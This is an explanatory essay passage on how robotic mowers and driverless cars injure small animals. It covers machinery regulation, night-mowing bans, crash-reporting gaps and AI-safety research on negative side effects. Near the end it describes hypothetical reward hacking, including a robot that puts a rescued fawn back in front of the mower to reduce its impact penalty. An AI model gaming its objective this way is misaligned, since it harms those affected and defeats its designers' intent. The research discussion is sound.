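A crash test for mowers would make manufacturers responsible for sparing small animals, whereas a town's ban on night mowing makes owners responsible. For the risks it covers, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the maker to act first. The maker must remove the hazard or, if that isn't possible, design the machine to keep the risk as small as it can be. It must then add protective measures, such as guards and sensors, against whatever danger is left. Only then may it turn to telling users about the risk that remains.

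### Blades first, then sensors, then the manual

The regulation hardly covers hedgehogs, so makers don't have to follow this order to protect them. The order is still sensible, because each step depends on more things going right than the one before it.

A mower needs blades, but its maker can make them less dangerous. Enerzine's *Des chercheurs développent un test pour évaluer la menace des tondeuses robotiques* recommends pivoting blades that can fold away under a protective surface. These give a hedgehog some protection even when the camera is dirty and the owner is asleep.

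Detection comes next because it can fail in more ways. If the maker puts a good camera on a machine with large fixed blades, the machine can still injure a hedgehog it fails to detect.

An instruction in the manual, such as "do not mow after dark", prevents an injury only if the owner reads, remembers and follows it. Under the regulation, makers must also tell users about risks that come from shortcomings in the protective measures. If that duty extended to hedgehogs, a maker whose camera missed one in 20 would have to tell buyers.

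The regulation also requires makers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. If applied to hedgehogs, this rule would favour a mower that parks itself at dusk over one that runs all night and comes with a warning.

Warnings are especially weak for robotic mowers, because owners who kept an eye on the lawn as instructed would lose the time they bought the machine to save. *Umsetzung eines nächtlichen Fahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz von Igeln* (Stadt München, 2025), a paper by Munich's environment department, gives the time saved as an important reason for buying a robotic mower and notes that owners don't usually watch it at night.

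Advice to mow by day is much easier to follow than advice to supervise the mower, because the owner only has to change one setting. Most mowers have a timer that makes this easy, according to the local website baldeneysee.ruhr. Advice about the schedule should therefore work better, though the owner still has to come across it.

### What a person on the spot can add

People who know a garden may know things that no maker does, such as that a hedgehog is raising her young behind the shed, or which gap in the fence the animals use. They can check the grass before mowing and stop the machine if something looks odd, even if they can't tell what it is.

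A person can respond to a situation that engineers did not design the machine to recognize. The taxi that killed KitKat had no driver who might have wondered why a woman was crouching by the front wheel.

Judgement can be useful even when it is slow. When a farmer has a meadow searched before mowing, the searchers can take a second look at a warm spot, which a driver with 1.2 seconds doesn't have time to do. The Bavarian city of Erlangen requires a similar search in gardens and parks. According to the city's *Hedgehog nature conservation* (2026), anyone using a brush cutter or lawn mower around trees and shrubs must check for hedgehogs before every use, all year round.

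Asking the operator to check for animals first works for a tool that somebody has to pick up, but a robotic mower starts by itself. If it runs five days a week for 30 weeks, the owner would have to check the lawn 150 times. At five minutes each, the checks would take 12.5 hours a season. Mowing the same lawn by hand for 40 minutes a week would take 20 hours, so the checks would use up more than half of the time saved. A hedgehog could also walk onto the lawn ten minutes after a check.

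Remote supervision doesn't solve this problem if one person has too many machines to watch. Suppose a supervisor has 20 mowers on a screen and looks at each one for 3 seconds in turn, so that a full round takes 60 seconds. If a hedgehog is in view for 10 seconds before the mower reaches it, the chance that the supervisor looks at that picture at all during those seconds is

(10 + 3) ÷ 60 = 22 percent.

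The supervisor must then recognise the hedgehog and stop the mower in the time left. With only two mowers, each round of checks would take 6 seconds, so the supervisor would always have a chance to see the hedgehog.

Companies can reduce the work of supervising machines by having them request human judgement when they are uncertain. This doesn't help with missed detections, because a mower that hasn't detected a hedgehog won't send a request.

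The Machinery Regulation discourages makers from relying too heavily on a person to watch the machine. Under its ergonomics rules, makers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and an emergency stop button may back up other safeguards but not replace them. Both rules are meant to protect people, but the same reasoning applies to protecting hedgehogs.

### Bans on night mowing

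Since few owners watch their mowers at night, many towns now restrict when the mowers may run. Cologne was the first large German city to do so. Since October 2024, according to the city's leaflet *Igelschutz in Ihrem Garten*, robotic mowers have had to stay off from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise, which is about eight and a half hours in midsummer.

Owners in Cologne can apply for an exemption if they prove that their mower doesn't endanger small animals. *Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (Stadt Karlsruhe, 2025) gives a rooftop lawn as an example. The city of Herne has copied the hours and the exemption, and it also requires the applicant to supply the proof. Proving this is easy for a roof but very hard for an ordinary garden, because a private owner can't run crash tests.

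Leipzig bans robot mowers after dark, with fines of up to 50,000 euros, according to Ananova's *Ban On Robot Mowers After Dark To Save Randy Hedgehogs*. Augsburg set the same maximum in August 2026 in its *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026).

Munich's noise rules have a similar effect, although that was not their purpose. They bar private owners from running robotic mowers between 20:00 and 08:00, which also protects hedgehogs. The city's environment department advised against adding an order under nature conservation law because it doubted that the legal conditions were met. It suggested that the mayor press for a national ban instead.

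According to Stadt München, the noise rules that limit the hours of commercial mowing don't apply to mowers that steer themselves, because the Bavarian environment ministry defines a lawn mower as one that a person guides or drives. The department thought this mattered little, because businesses probably don't use robotic mowers at night. But it shows that a rule written for machines with an operator can fail to cover autonomous ones.

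The presidium of the Deutscher Städtetag, the association of German cities, called on 21 January 2026 for an explicit night ban in the Federal Nature Conservation Act, according to *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (Stadt Karlsruhe, 2026). The previous federal government had drafted a ban on mowing non-commercial lawns at dusk or in the dark, unless people took suitable measures to prevent serious harm to vertebrates, but by May 2026 its successor had not taken up the draft. In September, the Ortenau district in south-west Germany was considering its own ban while waiting for a national solution, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Igel gegen Mähroboter*.

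Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, has gone further than the German cities. Its government announced a rule on robotic mowers on 9 April 2026 (Gouvernement wallon, *Communiqués de presse*, 2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24, citing the region's website, reports in *Nietypowy zakaz. Dotyczy robotów koszących i jeży* that the rule bans mowing from 18:00 to 09:00, except on sports pitches and where public safety requires it.

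Fixed hours are easier to remember than sunset times, but they match hedgehogs' active hours less closely. In mid-October, the sun sets in Munich at about 18:25, so a mower that stops at 20:00 on weekdays can run for an hour and a half after sunset. Young hedgehogs are often still out feeding at that time of year. Wallonia's earlier limit mostly avoids this problem, but it also stops mowers almost four hours before sunset in midsummer.

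All these bans also move mowing into the hours when children and pets are most likely to be on the lawn. This makes the safety tests with model feet more important, but it isn't a strong argument against the bans, because people are also around then to step in.

### The Bern government's objections

Members of parliament from four parties in the Swiss canton of Bern have proposed restricting or banning night mowing. The cantonal government opposed the motion in a reply published on 23 November 2026. According to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026), the government argued that injuring or killing protected species such as hedgehogs is already punishable, and that cantonal and local authorities don't have the staff to enforce a night ban. It also saw an advantage in the current law, which punishes actual harm to an animal instead of behaviour that is only potentially dangerous.

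The cantonal parliament makes the final decision on the motion. It had not debated the motion when Tierwelt reported on it on 24 November, and the motion is not among the decisions from the first day of the winter session in La Télé's *Grand Conseil bernois* (2026).

The government's preference for punishing actual harm has some merit. On most nights a mower meets no hedgehog, and an owner with a walled courtyard may never hurt one, so a ban restricts some people who would cause no injury. But exemptions like Cologne's can deal with the clearest cases, and punishment works badly when nobody sees the harm.

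Suppose robotic mowers injure 100 hedgehogs in one summer. People find 20 of them, a vet can attribute 10 of those injuries to a robotic mower, and someone can trace one hedgehog to a particular garden. One owner might then face a penalty, but nobody would face one for the other 99 injuries. These numbers are invented, but real injuries are also hard to trace, because a hedgehog can't report where it was hurt and an owner who was asleep may not know.

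A night ban is easier to enforce because a breach is visible even when no animal gets hurt. If a mower runs on 100 nights and a neighbour has a 1 percent chance of noticing and reporting it each night, the chance of at least one report over the summer is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

The authority still has to follow up the report, and Bern says it lacks the staff. But this shortage is an even bigger problem for the current law than for a ban, because tracing an injured hedgehog to a garden takes far more work than answering a neighbour's complaint.

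Unintentional harm to a protected species isn't always illegal. *Règlement concernant la protection animale* (2021), from the Belgian municipality of Ohey, describes the legal protection of hedgehogs there as a ban on intentionally killing or disturbing them. An owner who left a mower running could argue that the ban doesn't cover him. In Germany, according to Stadt München, the ban on killing specially protected animals also applies to unintentional killing.

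Karlsruhe makes an argument similar to Bern's, pointing out that German law already forbids injuring wild animals without good reason, so a night ban would only spell out an existing prohibition. An explicit ban is still useful because an owner can tell whether the mower is running during banned hours, but not whether it is about to hit a hedgehog. Lawmakers forbid drink-driving for much the same reason, although most drunk drivers don't hit anyone.

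It is harder to say whether bans work in practice, because a lack of reports is weak evidence. Karlsruhe asked Cologne about its ban and learned that nobody had reported any breaches. Owners in Cologne may comply, or their neighbours may not know where to complain. Karlsruhe had no ban, yet it had also received no reports of mowers running at night or of hedgehogs injured by them.

The Bern government also believes that hedgehogs suffer mainly from a lack of natural gardens and hiding places, and that the main problem with mowers is public ignorance of the danger. The first claim is plausible. Wallonia's rescue centres took in nearly 7,000 hedgehogs in 2023, according to Head Topics' *Wallonie : Un arrêté encadre l'usage des robots-tondeuses pour protéger la faune nocturne*, while TVN24 puts the number injured by robotic mowers at several hundred a year. If that means 300 to 900, mowers account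 for roughly 4 to 13 percent of the hedgehogs in care, and most needed help for other reasons. But this isn't a good argument against restricting night mowing, since the restriction imposes very little burden and a government can encourage hedges as well.

### A ban, a default, a certificate or a leaflet

Authorities could also require makers to build protections into the mower. Germany's Green party has proposed this in the federal parliament, according to *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter*, an article on a German technology site. New mowers sold from 2027 would have a lock that stops them running from an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise, whatever the owner's settings. Makers would have to provide a free update by March 2027 for mowers already in use that have a light sensor, an internet connection or an app. From 2030, makers could sell only mowers that had passed a test for detecting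 and avoiding hedgehogs.

| Measure | Main cost | How enforceable it is | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night ban | Lost mowing hours and some staff time | Weak, because authorities depend on neighbours' reports | Owners |
| Daytime default | A small software change | Easy to check in the factory setting, but owners can change it | Makers, and owners who prefer to mow at night |
| Certification | Developing the test and redesigning mowers | Strong for new models, but doesn't reach mowers already sold | Makers, and buyers if prices rise |
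| User education | Leaflets and campaigns | None, because it is voluntary | Public authorities, and owners who follow the advice |

Making daytime-only operation the default probably offers the most protection for the money. It works even for owners who never read the manual, since they probably won't open the settings to change it either. It needs only a clock, so the machine doesn't have to recognise a hedgehog. Some makers already offer a night-time pause, so the technology exists.

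The weakness of a safe default schedule is that owners can change it. The Belgian environmental advice group écoconso notes that changing a mower's default schedule is often easy. It mentions this to encourage people to stop night mowing, but owners can just as easily switch to mowing at night. A maker could require them to read a short warning about hedgehogs and confirm the change before it takes effect.

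A built-in lock that prevents night mowing is stricter than a ban and easier to enforce. If a company sells 100,000 mowers of one model, an inspector can test a single mower overnight, whereas a ban would have to be checked in each of 100,000 gardens. The Greens also argue that rules for users are hard to check. However, a lock would also stop an owner from mowing a roof lawn at night, and a German law requiring one could conflict with EU rules that limit national restrictions on selling machinery.

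Neither a lock nor a default setting can be applied to an old mower without an app or a light sensor. For these machines, authorities have to rely on the owner, through a ban or education. The two work well together because newspapers report on bans, which helps inform owners. According to Stadt Karlsruhe, Cologne meant its order to attract attention, and it did so throughout Germany.

Education on its own has the weakest record, though the evidence is thin. The Munich councillors who asked for a ban argued that neither awareness campaigns nor makers' technical efforts had reversed the decline in hedgehogs. But roads, pesticides and lost habitat also contribute to that decline, so a campaign could prevent many mower injuries without changing the overall trend.

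Certification would help most where authorities want to exempt safe machines. In *Règlement relatif à la protection animale* (Ville de Fleurus, 2024), the Belgian town of Fleurus restricts night mowing only for mowers without a device for avoiding wildlife. The exemption rewards makers who improve their machines, but owners have no independent way to know whether such a device works. Certification would require makers to supply the proof that Cologne and Herne now demand from individual owners.

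The test should also follow the order in the Machinery Regulation. The Greens' proposal concentrates on detecting hedgehogs and driving around them, so a mower with dangerous blades could pass if it had a good camera, and a mower without a camera would fail even if it pushed hedgehogs aside unhurt. A test that counted injuries to the dummy would let makers choose between better sensors and safer blades.

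## Why do these harms go unnoticed?

Nobody knows how many hedgehogs mowers injure. If authorities knew, they would be more likely to require a crash test with hedgehog dummies. The numbers are also unknown for most other machines and small animals. Some injuries happen where nobody sees them. Others are reported to a company or regulator but not counted, because its forms and statistics have no category for them.

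### No witness and no complaint

A robotic mower usually works with nobody watching, and a hedgehog it cuts can't report the injury. Even collisions with large animals on public roads often go unrecorded. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Montana, where the transport department counted 60,858 carcasses in a decade while the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. If each carcass came from a separate collision, more than 37,000 collisions are missing from the patrol's records. The paper also cites an estimate that road crews recover five to ten carcasses for every collision in a police report.

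Collisions with small animals probably go unreported more often. A driver who hits a deer may need a police report for an insurance claim, but may not notice hitting a hedgehog. Road crews also have less reason to pick up a dead hedgehog, so carcass counts can't show how many of these collisions go unreported.

Driverless cars could improve on this because their sensors record every trip. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page from the US road-safety regulator, companies can generally report these cars' crashes promptly and in great detail. But a company can only report a crash it knows about. If the software fails to detect a cat, the car may hit it, and the death may go unrecorded because the impact barely changes the car's speed and little else in the data would prompt anyone to look.

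Companies also hear about crashes from people. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) records whether a company first learned of a crash from the vehicle, a complaint, the police, its own staff or the media. A wild animal has no owner to complain, so a company learns of its injury only if the car registers it or a bystander reports it.

### What companies must report when a driverless car hits an animal

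NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal crash-reporting rules for driverless cars. Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user". NHTSA defines a vulnerable road user as a person, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, so the term excludes cats and other animals.

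Companies report less serious crashes monthly, but only if the crash damages property, normally by more than $1,000. If the driverless car was the only vehicle in the crash, as it usually is when it hits an animal, any property damage counts, even a scratched bumper. A dead pet may also count as damaged property, although NHTSA's order doesn't mention animals. But a squirrel is nobody's property, so if a driverless car kills one and isn't damaged, the company apparently doesn't have to report it.

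California's rule has a similar gap. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes that cause death, injury or any property damage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. "Injury" presumably means injury to a person.

Federal reporting rules are much looser for cars that only assist a driver, such as those running Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Their makers must report a crash only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off or a vehicle hits a person outside a car. A Tesla could kill a dog without meeting any of these conditions. Most of these cars also belong to private owners, and NHTSA acknowledges that a maker may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

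### "No injuries reported"

When a company does report a collision with an animal, the federal form doesn't ask whether the animal was injured or survived. Under "Crash With", the company can choose "Animal" from a list that also includes pedestrians, vans and trees. The form has a field for the worst injury to an "involved party", but companies evidently don't count animals as parties.

Collisions with very different outcomes can look alike in crash reports. A Waymo hit a dog in San Francisco in November 2025, and its injuries were so severe that its owners had it put down. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270*, a copy of what appears to be the federal report on that crash, has the heading "Property Damage. No Injured Reported". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11698* has the same heading for a domestic animal that a Waymo hit in Austin that September. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11840*,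 on another Austin collision in the same month, has the heading "Unknown".

Anyone counting how many of these animals died has to read the written accounts, which describe animals inconsistently. Waymo's report on KitKat refers to a cat, but these three refer to "a domestic animal", so a search for "dog" could miss them.

Injuries that become apparent later are even less likely to be recorded. Companies have to update a report only if the crash met one of the criteria for a five-day report, and an injury to an animal isn't one of them. If a cat limps away from a driverless car and dies a week later, the company has no duty to correct its report, even if the owner tells it about the death. There is little evidence on how often this happens, because a study would have to follow animals that left the scene.

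Some state forms are more specific about the animal. According to the Mass Crash Report Manual, police in Massachusetts have one code for hitting a live deer and another for hitting any other live animal. An officer should record a deer that was already dead as a "fixed object" and any other dead animal as a "movable object". These codes help count collisions, but they describe only what the car hit.

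A change in reporting rules can quickly remove a harm from the statistics. In 2013, North Dakota stopped requiring reports of crashes in which nobody was hurt. Deer presumably crossed the roads as often as before, but recorded collisions with wildlife fell 96 percent, from 3,488 a year to 133, according to Bello and colleagues.

### Searching old crash reports for animals

Bello and colleagues tried to find wildlife collisions that officers had reported without recording an animal. They collected 4.9 million crash reports from 2007 to 2026 in Colorado, Utah, Iowa and Illinois, and trained a separate model for each state to recognise collisions with animals. Most of the reports involve cars with human drivers.

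They first removed every field that revealed whether a crash involved an animal, such as one in which the officer had entered "animal" as the first thing the car hit. They dropped a field if at least 85 percent of the reports with a particular entry were animal crashes and that entry covered at least 15 percent of all animal crashes. In Iowa, this removed 10 of 15 fields, including weather and lighting. Officers there use a shortened report for animal crashes and leave these fields blank, so a blank usually meant an animal crash. Iowa therefore has less information about these crashes than about others.

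The models then had to rely on the circumstances of each crash. In Utah, the typical animal crash involved a single vehicle that left an open stretch of road in the dark, outside rush hour. Utah's model scored 0.88 on a measure of how well a model ranks animal crashes above others, where 1 is perfect. Illinois's scored 0.87, Iowa's 0.80 and Colorado's 0.64. Animal crashes are about equally common in Utah and Colorado, but Utah's model had 23 report fields and Colorado's only 10. Adding Utah's fields one at a time raised its score from 0.16 to 0.87, which is good evidence that fuller reports make animal crashes easier to identify.

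Counting the crashes that a model flags gives the wrong total, because the model misses some animal crashes and flags some others by mistake. One of the corrections that Bello and colleagues tested uses the model's known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the reports that involve animal crashes and 1 percent of those that don't. If it flags 4.16 percent of all reports, the true share involving animal crashes is (4.16 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 4 percent.

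When the true share varied between 2 and 20 percent, this correction was off by an average of 0.08 percentage points, and a more elaborate one by 0.06. A simple count was off by 1.27 points. But the corrections could fail badly when a model trained on three states was used to estimate the share in the fourth. The corrected estimates for Iowa were between 1 and 3 percent, when the recorded share was 14 percent, and those for Illinois were almost zero, when the recorded share was 5.3 percent.

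The study doesn't measure how many animal crashes any state misses. To test the method, Bello and colleagues relabelled half of Colorado's known wildlife crashes as ordinary ones. This created a gap of 1.91 percentage points, which the method estimated at 1.89. The estimate is impressively close, but the model seems to have learned from the complete labels. A state that has always missed half of its wildlife crashes has no complete labels, and a model trained on its incomplete labels would tend to reproduce the official share.

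In a second test, closer to a real agency's situation, Bello and colleagues hid half of the wildlife crashes before training, and the model still flagged 86 percent of the hidden ones. A state could use such a model to pick out old reports for a person to check.

However, the method can only find animals in crashes that somebody reported. If a car kills a hedgehog and drives on, there is no report to search. The method also assumes that officers omit animals roughly at random. If they mostly omit small ones, the model will have few examples of small-animal crashes to learn from and will probably miss those crashes too.

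### What companies count, and what owners can't see

Companies usually measure how well a machine does its task and whether it hurts people. Waymo, for example, publishes figures on injuries to people, airbag deployments and 11 types of crash, but none of these would show an increase in the number of cats its cars kill.

Waymo has corrected the categories on the federal form when it thought they understated harm to a person. In one crash, a rider fell off a minibike and the empty bike tumbled into a Waymo. The form showed no injuries because the collision itself hadn't hurt the rider, but in October 2024 Waymo decided to count it as an injury crash, since the rider was hurt in the same chain of events. Five months later, it re-examined three crashes with small animals, but only to decide how much the collisions had changed the car's speed. It could have used the same reports to publish a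 count of injured animals.

Waymo at least sees all of its cars' reported crashes together, whereas injuries from lawn mowers are spread over thousands of gardens. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 mowers and each injures a hedgehog once every ten years on average. That is 10,000 injured hedgehogs a year, but a typical owner finds at most one in a decade and may reasonably put it down to bad luck. Unless owners report the injuries, the maker won't see a pattern either. These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any machine that rarely injures an animal and sells in large numbers.

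### Are datasets and AI ethics biased against animals?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that AI systems learn "speciesist" bias, meaning unfair treatment of animals because of their species, from the pictures and texts that people produce. They also argue that researchers who study fairness in AI overlook this bias because they think only about people.

One study tested image recognition on 100 pictures each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. It used five models trained on ImageNet, in which farm animals mostly appear outdoors. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals, and for four of them the difference in accuracy ranged from 21 to 46 percent.

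These models had trouble recognising animals in surroundings that were rare in their training pictures. But Hagendorff and colleagues didn't test whether the models had the same trouble with objects such as bicycles in unusual places. If the models did, the cause would be a general weakness of image recognition rather than a bias against animals.

The language tests by Hagendorff and colleagues are better evidence of bias. When they asked GPT-3, an early language model, what pigs are good for, it returned "pork, bacon, ham, sausages". For dogs, it returned companionship, hunting, herding and protection. Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, rated killing a cat as wrong, killing a pig as okay, and killing a pig on the street as cruel. The researchers accept that most people hold similar views, so calling these answers a fault depends on their ethical argument that pigs deserve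 better.

They infer that AI plays a significant role in perpetuating violence against animals. None of these tests measured whether anyone treated an animal worse after using such a system. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently.

Hagendorff and colleagues knew of only five earlier papers that argued for including animals in AI ethics. Interest has clearly grown since then, but it hasn't spread far into engineering. Tran and colleagues searched the proceedings of a leading conference on how people interact with automated vehicles, and found only papers that mentioned animals briefly or dealt with giving machines human traits. One expert they interviewed blamed human-centred thinking and the lack of any established way to represent animals' interests in decisions.

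This kind of bias would explain why a form has no field for an injured cat even though nobody decided to omit one. But this explanation is hard to test, because a missing field looks the same whatever the reason.

### Why KitKat became news

Waymo's cars had hit cats before KitKat. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-3010* describes a car with a test driver that hit one in Phoenix late one evening in April 2022, and its *Report 30270-8120* describes another Phoenix car that hit an apparent cat at 4:37 a.m. in June 2024. Neither became a national story. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the death of KitKat, "a beloved neighborhood cat", led to an outcry and calls for tighter regulation.

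One explanation is that people care more about a victim they can identify than about a number. KitKat had a name, a home in a shop and many customers who had petted him. The federal report doesn't give his name, and the public copy leaves out the exact date and the street, so someone who knew of him only from the database would have had few details to make them care about his death.

However, KitKat's case differed from the others in several ways. Witnesses could talk to reporters. He was sitting by a stationary car, so his death looked avoidable, while both Phoenix cats had run or walked into the road. People in San Francisco were also already arguing about robotaxis. One case can't show how much his name mattered, but researchers could test this by giving people the same account of a cat's death with and without a name and a photograph.

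The attention may even have affected whether KitKat's death counted as harm. *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation of why the death qualifies. According to the explanation, it qualifies even though KitKat was not a person, because he was "a beloved community animal" and the shop's property. By that reasoning, a stray that nobody knew would probably not qualify. The OECD states that the database doesn't represent its official views.

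### Overlooked or accepted?

The explanations so far cover only injuries that people would act on if they noticed them. Companies may already know about other injuries and have decided that preventing them isn't worth the cost. One of the experts Tran and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a company that spares animals loses money because its deliveries take longer.

Some evidence supports this. Waymo reported the collisions and re-examined three of them, so at least some of its staff knew about them. Volvo designed a system to detect large animals, so its engineers must have considered animals and concentrated on those that endanger people. Makers of robotic mowers now discuss hedgehogs in their advertising, so they are clearly aware of them.

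A company can know about a harm without deciding to accept it. The analysts who classify Waymo's crashes may never talk to the engineers who decide when a car should brake. Each group could assume the other had decided whether the harm was acceptable.

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) is an example of a documented decision. It explains why companies no longer have to report certain minor crashes, mainly those in which another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car. NHTSA found that such reports rarely help it identify defects, and it wanted to save companies work. It received 14 comments on the reporting rules and left the rules unchanged.

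NHTSA doesn't mention animals in its replies to those comments, so it probably didn't deliberately leave out a field for their injuries. The extra work for companies is an unlikely reason. NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year and estimates that the whole reporting system takes companies 19,208 hours. If an extra box took five seconds per report, it would add about 13 hours. NHTSA may regard animals as outside its job, which is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause.

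The best evidence of whether a manufacturer weighed a harm would be its risk file, where engineers list a machine's hazards and what they did about each. If a mower's file lists injuries to hedgehogs, estimates their number, compares this with the cost of a lower deck and marks the risk as acceptable, the company made a decision. If the file lists hedgehogs with no estimate and no reason, somebody thought of them but may not have weighed the harm.

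If a file doesn't mention hedgehogs, it is hard to tell why. The engineers may not have thought of them, or may have believed the law didn't require the file to cover them. The company may also have avoided putting the risk in writing because it feared a lawsuit.

Other records could help to show whether a company decided to disregard small animals or never considered them. A test plan that sets a minimum size for the animals a car must avoid shows that somebody chose the size. In software with hand-written rules, a small-animal category that is given zero weight suggests a decision, while the lack of any such category suggests that nobody considered them. Dated records can also show that a company learned of several injuries, had a cheap fix available and left the design alone for years, which would make it hard to believe that the company merely overlooked them.

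Companies rarely publish these documents, but NHTSA can request more information when it investigates a possible safety defect. It could ask Waymo whether the car had detected KitKat and what its software does when something goes under a car. It would probably have to justify the request by citing the danger to a child.

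## Can a machine avoid side effects that nobody specified?

A mower's software won't contain a rule about hedgehogs if its engineers never thought of them. AI researchers have worked on a general version of this problem for about ten years, mostly without animals in mind. They want machines that avoid damage even when nobody has listed what counts as damage.

An autonomous machine typically has an objective, a score that its software is designed to maximize. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective doesn't penalize breaking the vase and a route that does so scores higher if it saves half a second. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or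 damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident.

Amodei and colleagues expect most side effects to be bad because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change will usually make things worse. Their argument is based on human preferences, but similar reasoning applies to animals, since a random change to a healthy animal's body is far more likely to hurt it than to help.

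In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar reviewed the research that followed. They define negative side effects as undesired effects of a machine's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones, and attribute them to gaps in the machine's model of its surroundings. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house.

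The word "undesired" doesn't specify whose wishes count. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that wouldn't leave the street, until engineers added the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat the stopped car as the side effect, not the birds' fright. Amodei and colleagues come closer to including animals when they write that the real aim is to avoid harming the interests of other agents, but humans are the only agents they name.

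### Seven properties of a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The right-hand column applies them to a mower that cuts a hedgehog.

| Property | Possible values | A mower that cuts a hedgehog |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Often fatal for the hedgehog, but probably not enough for a maker to withdraw the mower |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible if the hedgehog dies |
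| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Usually avoidable with a short detour |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare for one mower, but possibly common across all those sold |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A matter of chance, because some mowers push the animal aside unhurt |
| Observability | The machine observes it fully, partly or not at all | Often not at all |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | Doesn't, because the lawn still gets cut |

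Engineers soon notice side effects that stop a machine from working, but those that don't interfere with its task are hard to identify at the design stage. The machine also can't learn from effects it doesn't observe.

A robot may also detect an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, it may register that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are unwelcome. Most of the remedies that researchers have proposed supply this missing value, whereas a mower that doesn't detect a hedgehog at all has a problem of perception.

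### Adding knowledge, asking people and setting limits

The most direct remedy is to add what is missing to the machine's model. Once engineers know that mowers cut hedgehogs, they can add a hedgehog category and subtract points for hitting one. This works well for harms people already know about. But a new objective can make the machine worse at its task or create new risks, so engineers have to retest the machine.

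A more ambitious method has the machine treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as a complete statement of it. A mower could then be cautious around a hedgehog because its designer probably wrote the objective with empty lawns in mind. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this method doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

People can also teach a machine by showing it what to do or correcting its mistakes. This requires someone to see the harm, which rarely happens on a lawn at night. People also teach some things badly. For example, someone guiding a robot arm that holds a knife across a kitchen may keep it clear of the stove but pay little attention to how close it comes to the cat.

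In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot ask about features the person neglected while teaching it. Their software identifies these features from patterns in the teaching data. It then shows the person two possible movements that differ mainly in one of them, such as the distance to a cat, and asks which is better. In simulations, the robot's behaviour after five questions scored 13 percent higher on average than with a standard method.

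The robot can ask about the cat only because distance to the cat is already on its list of features, which the method takes as given. A language model also judges which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot starts with a weight near zero for those. The language model would presumably judge distance to the cat relevant for a robot carrying a knife, but it might well judge distance to a hedgehog irrelevant for a machine described as cutting grass.

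Designers can specify what a machine may change instead of listing every harm it must avoid. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues review, the machine treats every feature it is uncertain about as locked. If it can't do the task without changing a locked feature, it asks a person which ones it may unlock, and it stops if side effects are unavoidable. A mower would be allowed to change the height of the grass and its own position, so a hedgehog would be off limits by default. This is a big improvement on a list of forbidden harms, because a forgotten item makes the machine too cautious instead of too dangerous. But the software can lock only features in its model.

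### Penalising impact

An impact penalty lowers the machine's score for changing the world more than its task needs. In principle, it requires no list of harms:

score = task reward − λ × distance between the current state and a baseline state

A state is the software's description of the world at one moment, and λ (lambda) sets how much impact matters compared with the task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the examples of a robot that should walk around a vase if it can and a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a sensible λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by hitting the vase but not the reward for the omelette. Cutting grass is a necessary effect of a mower's task, like breaking eggs for an omelette.

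The designer has to choose a baseline for measuring side effects, and the obvious choices have odd results. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the machine started, but the world also changes by itself. If a hedgehog in the middle of the lawn starts walking towards the hedge, a mower that loses points for every difference from the starting state can avoid a penalty by keeping it there. Krakovna and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt and so prevents a customer from eating it.

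Another baseline is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted. This baseline no longer penalises natural changes, but it can reward a machine for undoing its own good work. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying a fawn out of a meadow before mowing. If the robot had never acted, the fawn would be dead, so a living fawn counts as impact. The robot can collect its points and then reduce the penalty by putting the fawn back in front of the mower. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting and illustrate it with a vase on a conveyor belt.

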